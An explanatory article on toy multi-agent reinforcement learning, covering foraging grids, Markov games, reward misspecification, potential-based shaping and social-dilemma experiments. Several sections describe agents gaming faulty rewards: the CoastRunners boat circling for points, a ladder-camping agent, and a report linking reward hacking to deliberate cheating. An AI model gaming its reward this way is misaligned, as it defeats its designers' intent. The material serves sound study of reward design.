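# Toy multi-agent simulations in reinforcement learning: misspecified rewards, bugs and emergent behaviour

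## What these simulations are and where their surprises come from

A toy multi-agent simulation is a small artificial world, usually a grid or a simple game, in which several computer programs, called agents, act at once. Researchers train the agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. They use these worlds to study cooperation, competition and the division of labour. The agents often do things that nobody planned. Some of this behaviour is ingenious. Much of it results from a mistake in the reward or the program, and occasionally the supposed behaviour turns out not to have happened.

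### Two foragers on a grid

A standard example is level-based foraging, which the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses throughout. In one version, two robots start in the top corners of an 11-by-11 grid, with two items of food near the centre. Each robot and item has a level. Robots standing next to an item can collect it if they all try at the same step and their levels add up to at least the item's level. Both robots have level 1, so either can collect the level 1 item alone, but the level 2 item needs both.

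A separate agent controls each robot. At every step, the agent sees the whole board (the positions of both robots and which items are still there) and picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, try to collect, or do nothing. Taking the small item earns a robot 1/3, and taking the large item earns both robots 1/3 each. An episode, or one complete play of the game, ends when both items are gone or after 50 steps.

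The agents use Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a board state and one of its own actions. Each entry starts at zero and is a running estimate of the reward that will follow. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to its highest estimate for the new state, reduced by 1 percent because it lies in the future. It then moves the old entry one hundredth of the way towards that sum. At first the agent acts entirely at random, to try everything. Over the first 80,000 steps the share of random actions falls to 5 percent, and otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest entry.

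Albrecht and colleagues repeated the training 50 times. The agents learned the best joint behaviour the task allows, which takes 13 steps. The robot from the right-hand corner goes straight to the large item and waits, while the other collects the small item before coming to help. Nobody wrote a rule about waiting, which emerged from the rewards, the grid layout and the presence of a second learner. In this case, the behaviour was what the designers would have wanted.

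### The terms

The rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action is its policy. For the foragers this is a table; in larger experiments it is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward that an agent collects over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

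where $r$ is the reward at a given step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The foragers have a discount factor of 0.99. A reward at the thirteenth step then counts for about 89 percent of its face value and one at the fiftieth step for about 61 percent, and this gentle loss is the only thing that makes hurrying worthwhile.

The standard model of several agents acting in one changing world is the Markov game, which the textbook also calls a stochastic game. Altmann and colleagues define it by seven parts. With one letter for each, a game is the list

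$$M = (D, S, A, T, R, Z, O)$$

Here $D$ is the set of agents, $S$ the possible states of the world, $A$ the possible combinations of actions, $T$ the probabilities of moving from one state to another, $R$ the rewards, $Z$ the possible observations, and $O$ the function that gives each agent its observation of the state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities in $T$ depend only on the present state and actions. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) writes the return of agent $i$ as $R_i(\vec{\pi})$, a function of all the agents' policies. Much of the trouble in later experiments arises because each agent controls only one of those policies.

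Under partial observation, an agent sees only part of the state. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an 8 by 8 foraging grid in which each agent sees a 5 by 5 window centred on itself. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) narrows the window to 3 by 3, with two agents and two items, and collecting either item takes both agents. An agent with this narrower window may walk away from food that is two squares away, unless it can remember having seen the food earlier. This looks foolish to someone who can see the whole grid, but it may be the best the agent could do with what it saw.

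The two foragers are independent learners, which *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) defines as agents that each learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment. This keeps the problem small, because each agent has six actions to try in every state, while a single agent controlling both robots would have 36 combinations. In the textbook's experiment, such a central learner reached the same solution more slowly. But each independent learner's environment keeps changing because the other agent is learning too, so an action that worked well early in training may work badly later, even if the grid is the same. The usual proofs that Q-learning settles on a good policy therefore do not apply, and Albrecht and colleagues note that the known guarantees for several learners hold only in restricted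 kinds of game.

Self-play usually means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, as was done with programs for backgammon and Go. Some older literature uses the term more loosely, for any experiment in which all the agents run the same learning algorithm, which would include the foragers.

### The boat that went in circles

The best-known surprise in reinforcement learning involved a single learner. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, used it as the reward, and included the game in an internal benchmark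 for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

That figure compares points, which were the faulty measure, so it doesn't show how well the agent raced. More importantly, the post claims that circling scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. If so, longer training would not have fixed the behaviour, because circling was the better policy under the reward as written. Reward misspecification is the gap between the reward a designer wrote and the outcome the designer wanted. Behaviour that scores well by exploiting this gap is called specification gaming or, more commonly now,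 reward hacking.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, points out that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the path, unless the items reappear. The boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon. The paper concludes that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment it applies to. This seems right, and it makes blaming "the reward" partly a convention. The convention is still useful here, because the reappearing targets were a normal part of the game and the error was to treat the game's score as a measure of racing.

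The boat is now a stock example of how simple the early exploits were. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts it at the start of a progression that continues with deliberate cheating and ends with coordinated autonomous cyberattacks.

### Five sources of surprise

Surprises can come from five sources: a misspecified reward, a bug in the environment, the interaction of agents whose individual rewards look sound, an artefact of the code or the measurement, and learning that stopped short of a good policy. Invented changes to the foraging world can illustrate each one.

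Suppose first that the designer wants the foragers to clear the grid, rewards them for every item they pick up, and also gives them an action for putting an item down. A forager can then spend the whole episode picking up and dropping the same apple. The program does what the designer specified, and the fault is in the specification, as it was with the boat.

An environment bug occurs when the designer specifies the right thing but the program does something else. Suppose a coding error makes the reward routine run twice when two robots collect an item together, so that both receive double the reward. The robots would learn to wait for each other beside every item, including small ones that either could collect alone. A researcher who did not read the reward routine might well report this as a preference for teamwork. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar line between agents that game a training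 signal and agents that break the intended constraints of their world, though they acknowledge that their categories overlap. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek simulation, two of the six strategies that emerged relied on a design oversight.

A group of agents can behave badly even when the reward and the code are both correct. Suppose the foragers live among berry bushes that regrow as long as one berry remains, and each forager is rewarded for the berries it eats. A forager trained alone learns to leave the last berry so that the bush will regrow. Two foragers trained together strip the bushes bare, because the other forager may take whatever one leaves. Checking each reward separately would not reveal the problem, which appears only when the agents interact. Researchers call a group's behaviour emergent when nobody programmed it and no single agent would reveal it alone. Altmann and colleagues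 have defined the idea formally.

An artefact is a finding produced by the experimenter's code, settings or measurements. For example, a simulator might list two foragers in random order at the start of each episode, while the logging script records food by position in the list. Even if one forager took nearly everything, the log would show an even split across episodes, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the agents had learned to share. An artefact like this differs from a bug that agents exploit because the agents gain nothing from the error. Subtler artefacts can arise without an outright mistake. Papoudakis and colleagues warn that implementation details significantly affect the returns an algorithm achieves. They reported both the best evaluation during training and the average over all evaluations, and these two measures can rank the same algorithms differently.

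Finally, the learning itself may have stalled. Some tasks in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* penalise an agent by 0.1 for every failed attempt to pick up food. With the same penalty, the textbook's two foragers would learn to leave the large item alone, although collecting it together would reward them both. Early in training they still act at random, so when both are beside the item and one tries to collect it, the other joins in only one time in six. The attempt therefore earns 1/3 with probability 1/6 and loses 0.1 with probability 5/6, an average loss of nearly 0.03.

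The textbook describes the same mechanism in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Both earn 4 if they both hunt stag, but a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Hunting hare earns 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag earns 2 on average and hare 2.5, so early experience pushes both learners towards hare. As each hunts hare more often, the other's average reward for hunting stag falls, and they end up hunting hare for 2 each. This is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own, but so is hunting stag together. Settling on hare is counted here as stalled learning because the better outcome, once reached, would hold under the same rewards, so a different way of exploring might have found it. One could also fairly call it a failure of interaction.

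### Why the worlds are small

These causes can be hard to tell apart by watching the agents. Two foragers standing idle beside a large item look much the same whether a bug has disabled the collect action or unlucky early attempts have taught them not to use it. In a small simulation, a researcher can easily change one thing and rerun the experiment to find the cause.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on more than 2,000 publications, separates the environment (its states, actions and the rules that lead from one state to the next) from the task (the reward, the starting position, the discount factor and the end of the episode). A researcher who suspects the reward can keep the environment and change only the reward. Training one forager alone shows whether the odd behaviour depends on other agents. If the behaviour disappears with more exploration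 or longer training, the learning had stalled. An artefact of measurement should disappear when somebody else writes the measuring code, though in practice people seldom do this unless a result already looks suspicious.

The small size of these simulations also helps. Two robots on 121 squares and two items that are either present or gone make fewer than 60,000 possible states, so a researcher can print out an agent's whole table. Altmann and colleagues chose simple grids for their experiments so that they could visualise the learned behaviour in depth. Luo and colleagues place such grids among the early "toy problems" that researchers built to check theoretical results. Most of the field has moved on to richer worlds, but papers on new methods still use the grids.

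Training runs in these simulations can need little computing power. Papoudakis and colleagues, who released the foraging world as open-source software, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks without graphics processors, and every run outside the StarCraft battles used one ordinary processor core. But chance affects every training run, so researchers have to repeat each several times, and the computing time adds up. The whole comparison took 138,916 processor hours, or nearly sixteen years on a single processor, not counting the search for good settings.

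## Theory: how sound-looking individual rewards give an unwanted joint result

Testing each agent alone can give a misleading picture of how a team will perform. Agents that do well alone may interfere with each other, and one that seems incapable by itself may do well with a partner. Several theoretical results explain how this happens and which changes to a reward can help.

### Splitting one goal among several agents

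Altmann and colleagues describe how a multi-agent system is built in stages. The designer starts with a global specification, which is a goal for the whole system, such as collecting all the coins on a grid in as few steps as possible. An agent cannot learn from this directly, because it controls only its own moves and often sees only its own surroundings. So the designer writes a separate specification for each agent by choosing what it observes and what earns it a reward. Training turns each specification into a policy, and the policies run together in one environment.

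This process involves two approximations. First, the individual specifications split from the global one may not add up to it, because it is easy to simulate what several agents do together but hard to work backwards from a desired result to each agent's part in it. Second, training often produces a policy that meets its own specification only most of the time. Training error affects all machine learning, and Altmann and colleagues trace emergent behaviour mainly to the split. They assume that the global specification is right, so their account leaves out cases like the boat race, where the designer specified the wrong goal.

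Their definition of emergence uses a test $\mathcal{F}$, which is true if some behaviour meets the specification and false otherwise. With $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$ and $\pi$ for all the policies running together, a system has an emergent property if

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \cdots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every policy passes the test alone. The worrying case is when every policy passes but the group fails. Read literally, the formula also covers welcome results, such as two foragers together collecting an item that neither could collect alone. Altmann and colleagues later restrict the term to failures, in which the agents meet all the individual specifications but violate the global one.

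Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds to demonstrate this. An agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for each target it reaches. It observes only its own position and that of its nearest target, so it cannot see the other agent. They trained the agents separately and then ran them together, as a factory might combine machines from different vendors.

In the coin-quadrant world, two agents have to collect five coins that lie along a quarter circle. The left agent starts equally far from the top left coin and the bottom right coin. If it heads for the bottom right coin, the other agent, which starts four steps closer, gets there first. The same thing then happens at each remaining coin, so the left agent trails behind while the other agent collects all five in 20 steps.

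The failure is worse in the two-rooms world, where the agents start on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, equally far from it, and each has to reach a target in the other room. They arrive at the doorway at the same moment and neither can get through. They are still stuck there when the run ends after 30 steps.

Altmann and colleagues fixed both worlds by changing what the agents observed or were rewarded for. In the coin-quadrant world, they changed how an agent measures its distance to a coin, adding the distance to the other agent if that agent is in the way. This added 4 to the left agent's distance to the bottom right coin, so it went up instead and collected the top two coins. In the two-rooms world, they gave one agent an additional target to visit first. The detour took two steps, and both agents then reached their targets in 13 steps on average, though training worked properly in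 only six of ten attempts.

Altmann and colleagues also tested agents that calculate a route instead of learning one. These agents got stuck in the same ways until the researchers made the penalty for each step depend on the agent's position. With that change, the agents needed an average of 16.8 steps in the two-rooms world. Since agents that learned nothing also failed, the problem was probably the task each agent received, not the learning.

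The repairs worked, saving at least four steps on average in 20 random arrangements of coins, 15 of which had produced the chasing. But Altmann and colleagues designed them after seeing what went wrong, and the new distance measure gives an agent some of the information it had lacked about its partner. The experiment also doesn't show whether agents that trained together would have jammed in the doorway, because these agents never met during training.

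### Two wolves and a boulder

Training agents together does not guarantee a good result either. In an invented game, two wolves hunt a sheep on a field with boulders. Each step gives a wolf a reward of −0.1, which is meant to make it hurry. When the sheep is caught, each wolf that is chasing it receives 10. A wolf that hits a boulder receives −1 and its episode ends. Later rewards are not discounted.

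Suppose that two wolves need 60 steps to catch the sheep and a lone wolf needs 150. Two chasers then earn 10 − 6 = 4 each, while a lone chaser ends up with 10 − 15 = −5. To keep things simple, let each wolf either chase to the end or run into a boulder at once. One wolf's return is then:

| | Other wolf chases | Other wolf crashes |
|---|---|---|
| This wolf chases | +4 | −5 |
| This wolf crashes | −1 | −1 |

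If both wolves chase, neither gains by switching, because crashing would lower its reward from +4 to −1. The same is true if both crash, because chasing alone would lower a wolf's reward from −1 to −5. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although both wolves earn more in the first.

A wolf's best choice depends on what it can expect from its partner. If the partner chases with probability $p$, chasing earns on average

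$$4p - 5(1-p) = 9p - 5$$

which is better than −1 only if $p$ is greater than 4/9. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each wolf chases with probability exactly 4/9, but the slightest change in either wolf's habits tips both towards one of the other two.) The structure is that of the Stag Hunt. Here, though, the designer created the dilemma by accident, with a step cost that looks harmless.

With a step penalty of $c$, a lone chaser earns $10 - 150c$, which is better than the −1 for crashing if $c$ is below 11/150, or about 0.073. Chasing is then the better choice whatever the other wolf does, so the bad equilibrium disappears. If $c$ is above 11/60, or about 0.183, crashing is better even when both wolves would chase together. A penalty of 0.1 falls between these values, where both outcomes are stable.

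Somebody watching the trained wolves run into boulders might blame the collision code or think the penalty for crashing was too low. Raising that penalty above 5 would work, because crashing would then be worse than chasing alone. Testing one wolf by itself would not help the designer much, because a lone wolf does best by crashing and the test would not show that a pair can do well.

In games like this, the rewards determine which outcomes are stable, and the learning process determines which of these the agents reach. Theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Wolves that begin by moving at random are at a disadvantage, because a random walker will probably hit a boulder long before it completes a chase of 60 steps. Each wolf therefore gets most of its early experience after its partner has gone.

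### Learning while the partner changes

Like the foragers, each wolf learns in an environment that changes as its partner learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that this happens because the outcome depends on the combined actions of all the agents, even though the rules of the world stay fixed.

Suppose each wolf keeps a running estimate of the reward for chasing and, like the foragers, moves it one hundredth of the way towards each new result. At first its partner chases in 30 percent of hunts, so the estimate settles near −2.3. The wolf then starts crashing instead and chases in only 5 percent of hunts.

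Now the partner improves and chases 60 percent of the time. Chasing would earn the wolf 0.4 on average, which is better than −1. But the wolf needs about 65 more chases before its estimate for chasing rises above −1, and because it chases only once in twenty hunts, that takes about 1,300 hunts. Meanwhile, the partner is hunting beside a wolf that nearly always crashes, so its chases earn −4.55 on average. It will probably stop chasing long before the first wolf learns that chasing has become the better choice. Both wolves respond sensibly to their experience, but that experience is out of date. Pricing programs that learn against one another face the same problem.

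Devlin and Kudenko state that independent learners will settle on some equilibrium if they train for long enough. The textbook by Albrecht and colleagues gives narrower guarantees. Even if the learners do settle on an equilibrium, nothing ensures that it will be the best one.

Partial observation makes the problem worse because different situations can look the same to an agent. In the two-rooms world, an agent receives the same observation whether the doorway is free or the other agent is standing in it, so its policy has to respond the same way in both cases.

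The wolves would have this problem if they could not see each other. Suppose a wolf's partner is chasing in 30 percent of hunts and has crashed in the rest. If the wolf could see its partner, it would chase when the partner was chasing and crash otherwise, for an average reward of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.5. If it cannot, it has to choose between always chasing, which averages −2.3, and always crashing, which gives −1. It therefore crashes, even when its partner is chasing. If the partner's behaviour later changes, the wolf's observations do not show the change.

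### When agents can game a proxy reward

In the wolf game, the reward at least ranks a successful joint hunt highest. Often a reward is only a proxy, a stand-in for what the designer really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ its expected return under the proxy. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

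$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the proxy favours one policy and the true reward favours the other.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because cleaning one room never gets more reward than cleaning two.

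That safety depends on the robot not acting at random. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The second policy is worth 1.9 to the owner but only 0.9 under the proxy, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them rates all policies equally. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and there is nearly always a small change to those frequencies that raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. The problem remains if the agent is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.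 But if it is restricted to a finite set of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be safe.

Skalse and colleagues say that this standard is very demanding. A proxy for washing dishes fails it if some policy washes no dishes and solves climate change instead, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for almost any proxy, but it doesn't show that agents will usually find the flaw.

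The theorem concerns a single agent, but it also applies to a team in which one agent is learning and the others keep their policies fixed, because the others are then in effect part of the learner's environment. The learner's own reward is a proxy for the team's. Unless the two rewards rank the learner's policies in the same order, or one of them gives every policy the same value, some change of policy increases the learner's reward and decreases the team's.

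The double crash can remain an equilibrium even when the two rankings agree. Suppose the designer rewards each wolf with the pair's combined return. A joint hunt is then worth 8 to each wolf, a hunt with one chaser −6, and a double crash −2. A wolf whose partner crashes still does better to crash as well. Sharing the reward does lower the threshold for chasing from 4/9 to 2/9, which should make the good outcome easier to reach.

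A flawed proxy may also work well for a while. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post about a paper for a 2024 machine-learning conference, represents every possible policy as a point inside a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each increase in a particular direction. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both. Once the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the true reward may then fall while the proxy keeps rising. The post suggests stopping training before this can happen, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the two directions.

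One reader objected that the worst failures come from proxies that stop being even roughly right under new conditions, citing a British bounty on dead snakes that people collected by farming snakes. One of the authors replied that their measure often fails to match how close two rewards seem in practice, because it gives every state and action equal weight. The geometry explains how a decent proxy can turn bad, but a designer who has overlooked a problem like snake farming will not know the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

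### Rewarding the means to an end

A common mistake in designing a proxy is to reward progress as if it were success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an example with three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1, and can either stay there or go on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and leads back to the common state.

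Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer then regards the intermediate state as a sign of progress and gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1. A full round now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Under the true reward, this is the worst possible policy because it loses 1 at every step.

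Marklund and colleagues consider proxy rewards that mix the true reward of a state with its value, meaning the future reward an agent can expect from there. They prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, produces the worst possible policy if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. This failure requires highly rewarding states that the agent cannot visit often, and unrewarding but promising states where it can linger. The proof covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real proxies are unlikely to fit their exact definition of a mixture.

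The same mistake can enter a reward learned from people's choices. A person comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing has been achieved yet. If the program assumes that people judge only what happened in the clip, it will treat the promising position as a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that other researchers trained this way on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top rung.

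### Shaping: paying for progress safely

Designers have a good reason to pay for progress. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts at random may hardly ever receive it. Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do it without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For moving from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

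$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state but has to pay the gain back if it returns.

In the example of the forager that picks up an apple and drops it again, let the potential be the number of apples it is holding. Picking one up adds $\gamma$ to the reward, and dropping it at the next step subtracts 1. Discounted back to the pickup, that subtraction is worth $\gamma$, so the two cancel exactly and the forager gains no reward from picking up and dropping the apple.

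The same cancellation works over a whole run. As Devlin and Kudenko show, the potential of every state along the way is added once and subtracted once, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change its starting state $s_0$, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If an episode ends after $T$ steps, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over. The designer can remove it by setting the potential $\Phi$ to zero wherever an episode ends.

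Only this form of added reward is always safe. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form. Marklund and colleagues describe one such failure from 1998, in which an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely. In their own three-state example, the designer could safely use the value of each state as a potential. Staying in the intermediate state would then earn no bonus, because the potential would not change.

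Part of the guarantee still holds with several agents. Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. If the other agents keep their policies, shaping shifts the return of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so switching policy raises the agent's return only if it would have done so without shaping. But the proof does not establish which equilibrium the agents will reach, and shaping can change that by changing what they try early on. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had shown that for a single Q-learner, shaping has the same effect as starting the Q-table with the potentials filled in. Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to several learners. Shaping therefore acts as a set of initial value estimates, which can decide which equilibrium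 the agents reach when a game has several.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and the reward is 10 if the picks match and −10 if they differ. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. The researchers trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated this 100 times for each kind of shaping.

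Without shaping, the agents reached the best behaviour 72 percent of the time. Potentials that favoured matching raised this to 100 percent, and potentials that favoured mismatching reduced it to zero. Agents given the mismatching potentials learned to take the safe branch, as the theorem allows, rather than to mismatch. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for the agents without shaping, so fast learning did not show that the potentials were helpful.

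For comparison, Devlin and Kudenko gave another set of agents bonuses that were never subtracted later, including 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching. These bonuses changed the game so that a mismatch earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match only 10 + 10 = 20, and the agents learned to mismatch deliberately.

A shaping bonus based on a potential that rises as a wolf gets closer to the sheep, and falls to zero when its episode ends, would leave every difference in the table unchanged, so crashing together would remain an equilibrium. The bonus might still keep both wolves chasing long enough to raise each one's estimate of the probability that the other will chase above 4/9. Cutting the step penalty to 0.07 would remove the bad equilibrium, but the guarantee for shaping doesn't cover that change. It would also reduce the penalty for every slow hunt, so the designer would have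 to check what else the wolves might do with the extra time.

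## Grid-world experiments: scarcity, limited sight and self-interest

An agent in a real grid world has to build a chase, an attack or a trade out of single steps and turns, whereas the wolves in the invented game simply chose to chase or to crash. The difficulty of learning these sequences can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the reward does. Several experiments vary one condition of a small world, such as the food supply, and record what simple learners do.

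### Scarce apples and a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

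Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. Both agents learn independently using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the foragers' table of estimates. The network is tiny, with two layers of 32 units. The researchers trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, varying how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit.

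The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

An invented example shows why both settings matter. Suppose one apple appears every five steps and two agents share the apples equally, so each gets one every ten steps. An agent that removes its rival for 25 steps gets 2.5 extra apples. If aiming takes ten steps, the agent misses one apple while it aims, for a net gain of 1.5. If the rival is out for only five steps, the agent gets half an extra apple, for a net loss of half an apple. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival gains it nothing.

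Leibo and colleagues call frequent firing defection and infrequent firing cooperation. To find out what kind of game the agents were playing, they matched policies trained with plentiful apples and policies trained with scarce apples against each other and recorded the average returns. They say a game involves greed if attacking a peaceful partner earns more than staying peaceful, and fear if attacking an attacker earns more than staying peaceful. Most versions of Gathering that posed a dilemma involved both, making them Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking but both would do better if neither did.

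Greed and fear here are comparisons between average returns. They describe the game rather than anything inside the agent, whose reward doesn't depend on the rival's losses. The measure of aggression is also crude, because it counts shots rather than hits. An untrained agent that picks among eight actions at random fires on about one step in eight, so an agent that rarely fires after training may simply have dropped an action that never increased its reward.

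### Larger networks, opposite effects

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, each wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are in range. Raising this bonus or widening the distance led to more joint captures. Some pairs learned to meet first and then chase the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

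When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger networks, the agents in Gathering fired more and the wolves in Wolfpack hunted alone less. If firing counts as greed and joint hunting as cooperation, larger networks made agents greedier in one game and more cooperative in the other. A theory based only on each game's table of returns would predict similar behaviour in both, because Wolfpack, like Gathering, can be a Prisoner's Dilemma when reduced to such a table.

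The researchers attribute this to the larger network's ability to learn the harder behaviour. In Gathering, attacking is harder because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, whereas it can pick apples while mostly ignoring the other agent. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder because a wolf has to account for its partner's position.

This explanation is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues inferred the difficulty from the structure of the games and did not measure it separately. A direct test would reward agents for hitting a rival and compare how well small and large networks learn to aim. If small networks did just as well, the explanation would fail for Gathering.

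Two other settings each affected defection the same way in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, in Gathering probably because the benefit of an attack comes only later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering the extra experience improves dodging more than aiming, but they could have explained the opposite result just as easily by saying that it improves aiming more.

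Researchers still study these games, called sequential social dilemmas, and *SocialJax* (2025) is an evaluation suite for them. Bugs in public versions of the environments can complicate comparisons with the original results.

### Stripping the commons

The invented foragers that stripped their berry bushes have a close counterpart in the commons game of Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Twelve agents collect apples, and the chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

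| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

The agents use the same kind of learning as in Gathering and see 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. They also have a beam, which here removes a rival from the game for 25 steps with a single hit. Hitting a rival earns no reward.

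An agent trained alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. With twelve agents on a larger map, training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked what they came across and gradually stopped using the beam, while apples were plentiful. Then they became so good at collecting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they gathered less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

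In the last phase, which Perolat and colleagues call "maturity", the agents had learned to shoot one another rather than to harvest with restraint. When apples ran short, removing a rival left more for the shooter, and the habit spread to times when apples were less scarce. With several agents always out of the game, fewer were harvesting and the apples could grow back. Agents trained without the beam often exhausted the apples before the end of an episode, which supports the idea that the beam preserved the commons.

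The rescue was not the best possible outcome, because the average return was highest when seven agents did not shoot. Late in training, however, an agent earned a higher return by shooting, no matter how many of the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to shoot. The agents' returns alone would not have revealed any of this, so Perolat and colleagues also tracked how equally the agents shared the apples, how late in the episode they collected them, and how much time they spent out of the game.

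In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It stayed in a small part of the map, drove the others away and kept the apples there growing, while the others stripped the rest of the map. It also collected more than they did. Once its rivals were gone, the agent was in much the same position as one trained alone, which had always collected more by leaving some apples to regrow. This simpler account is enough to explain behaviour that looks like defending property.

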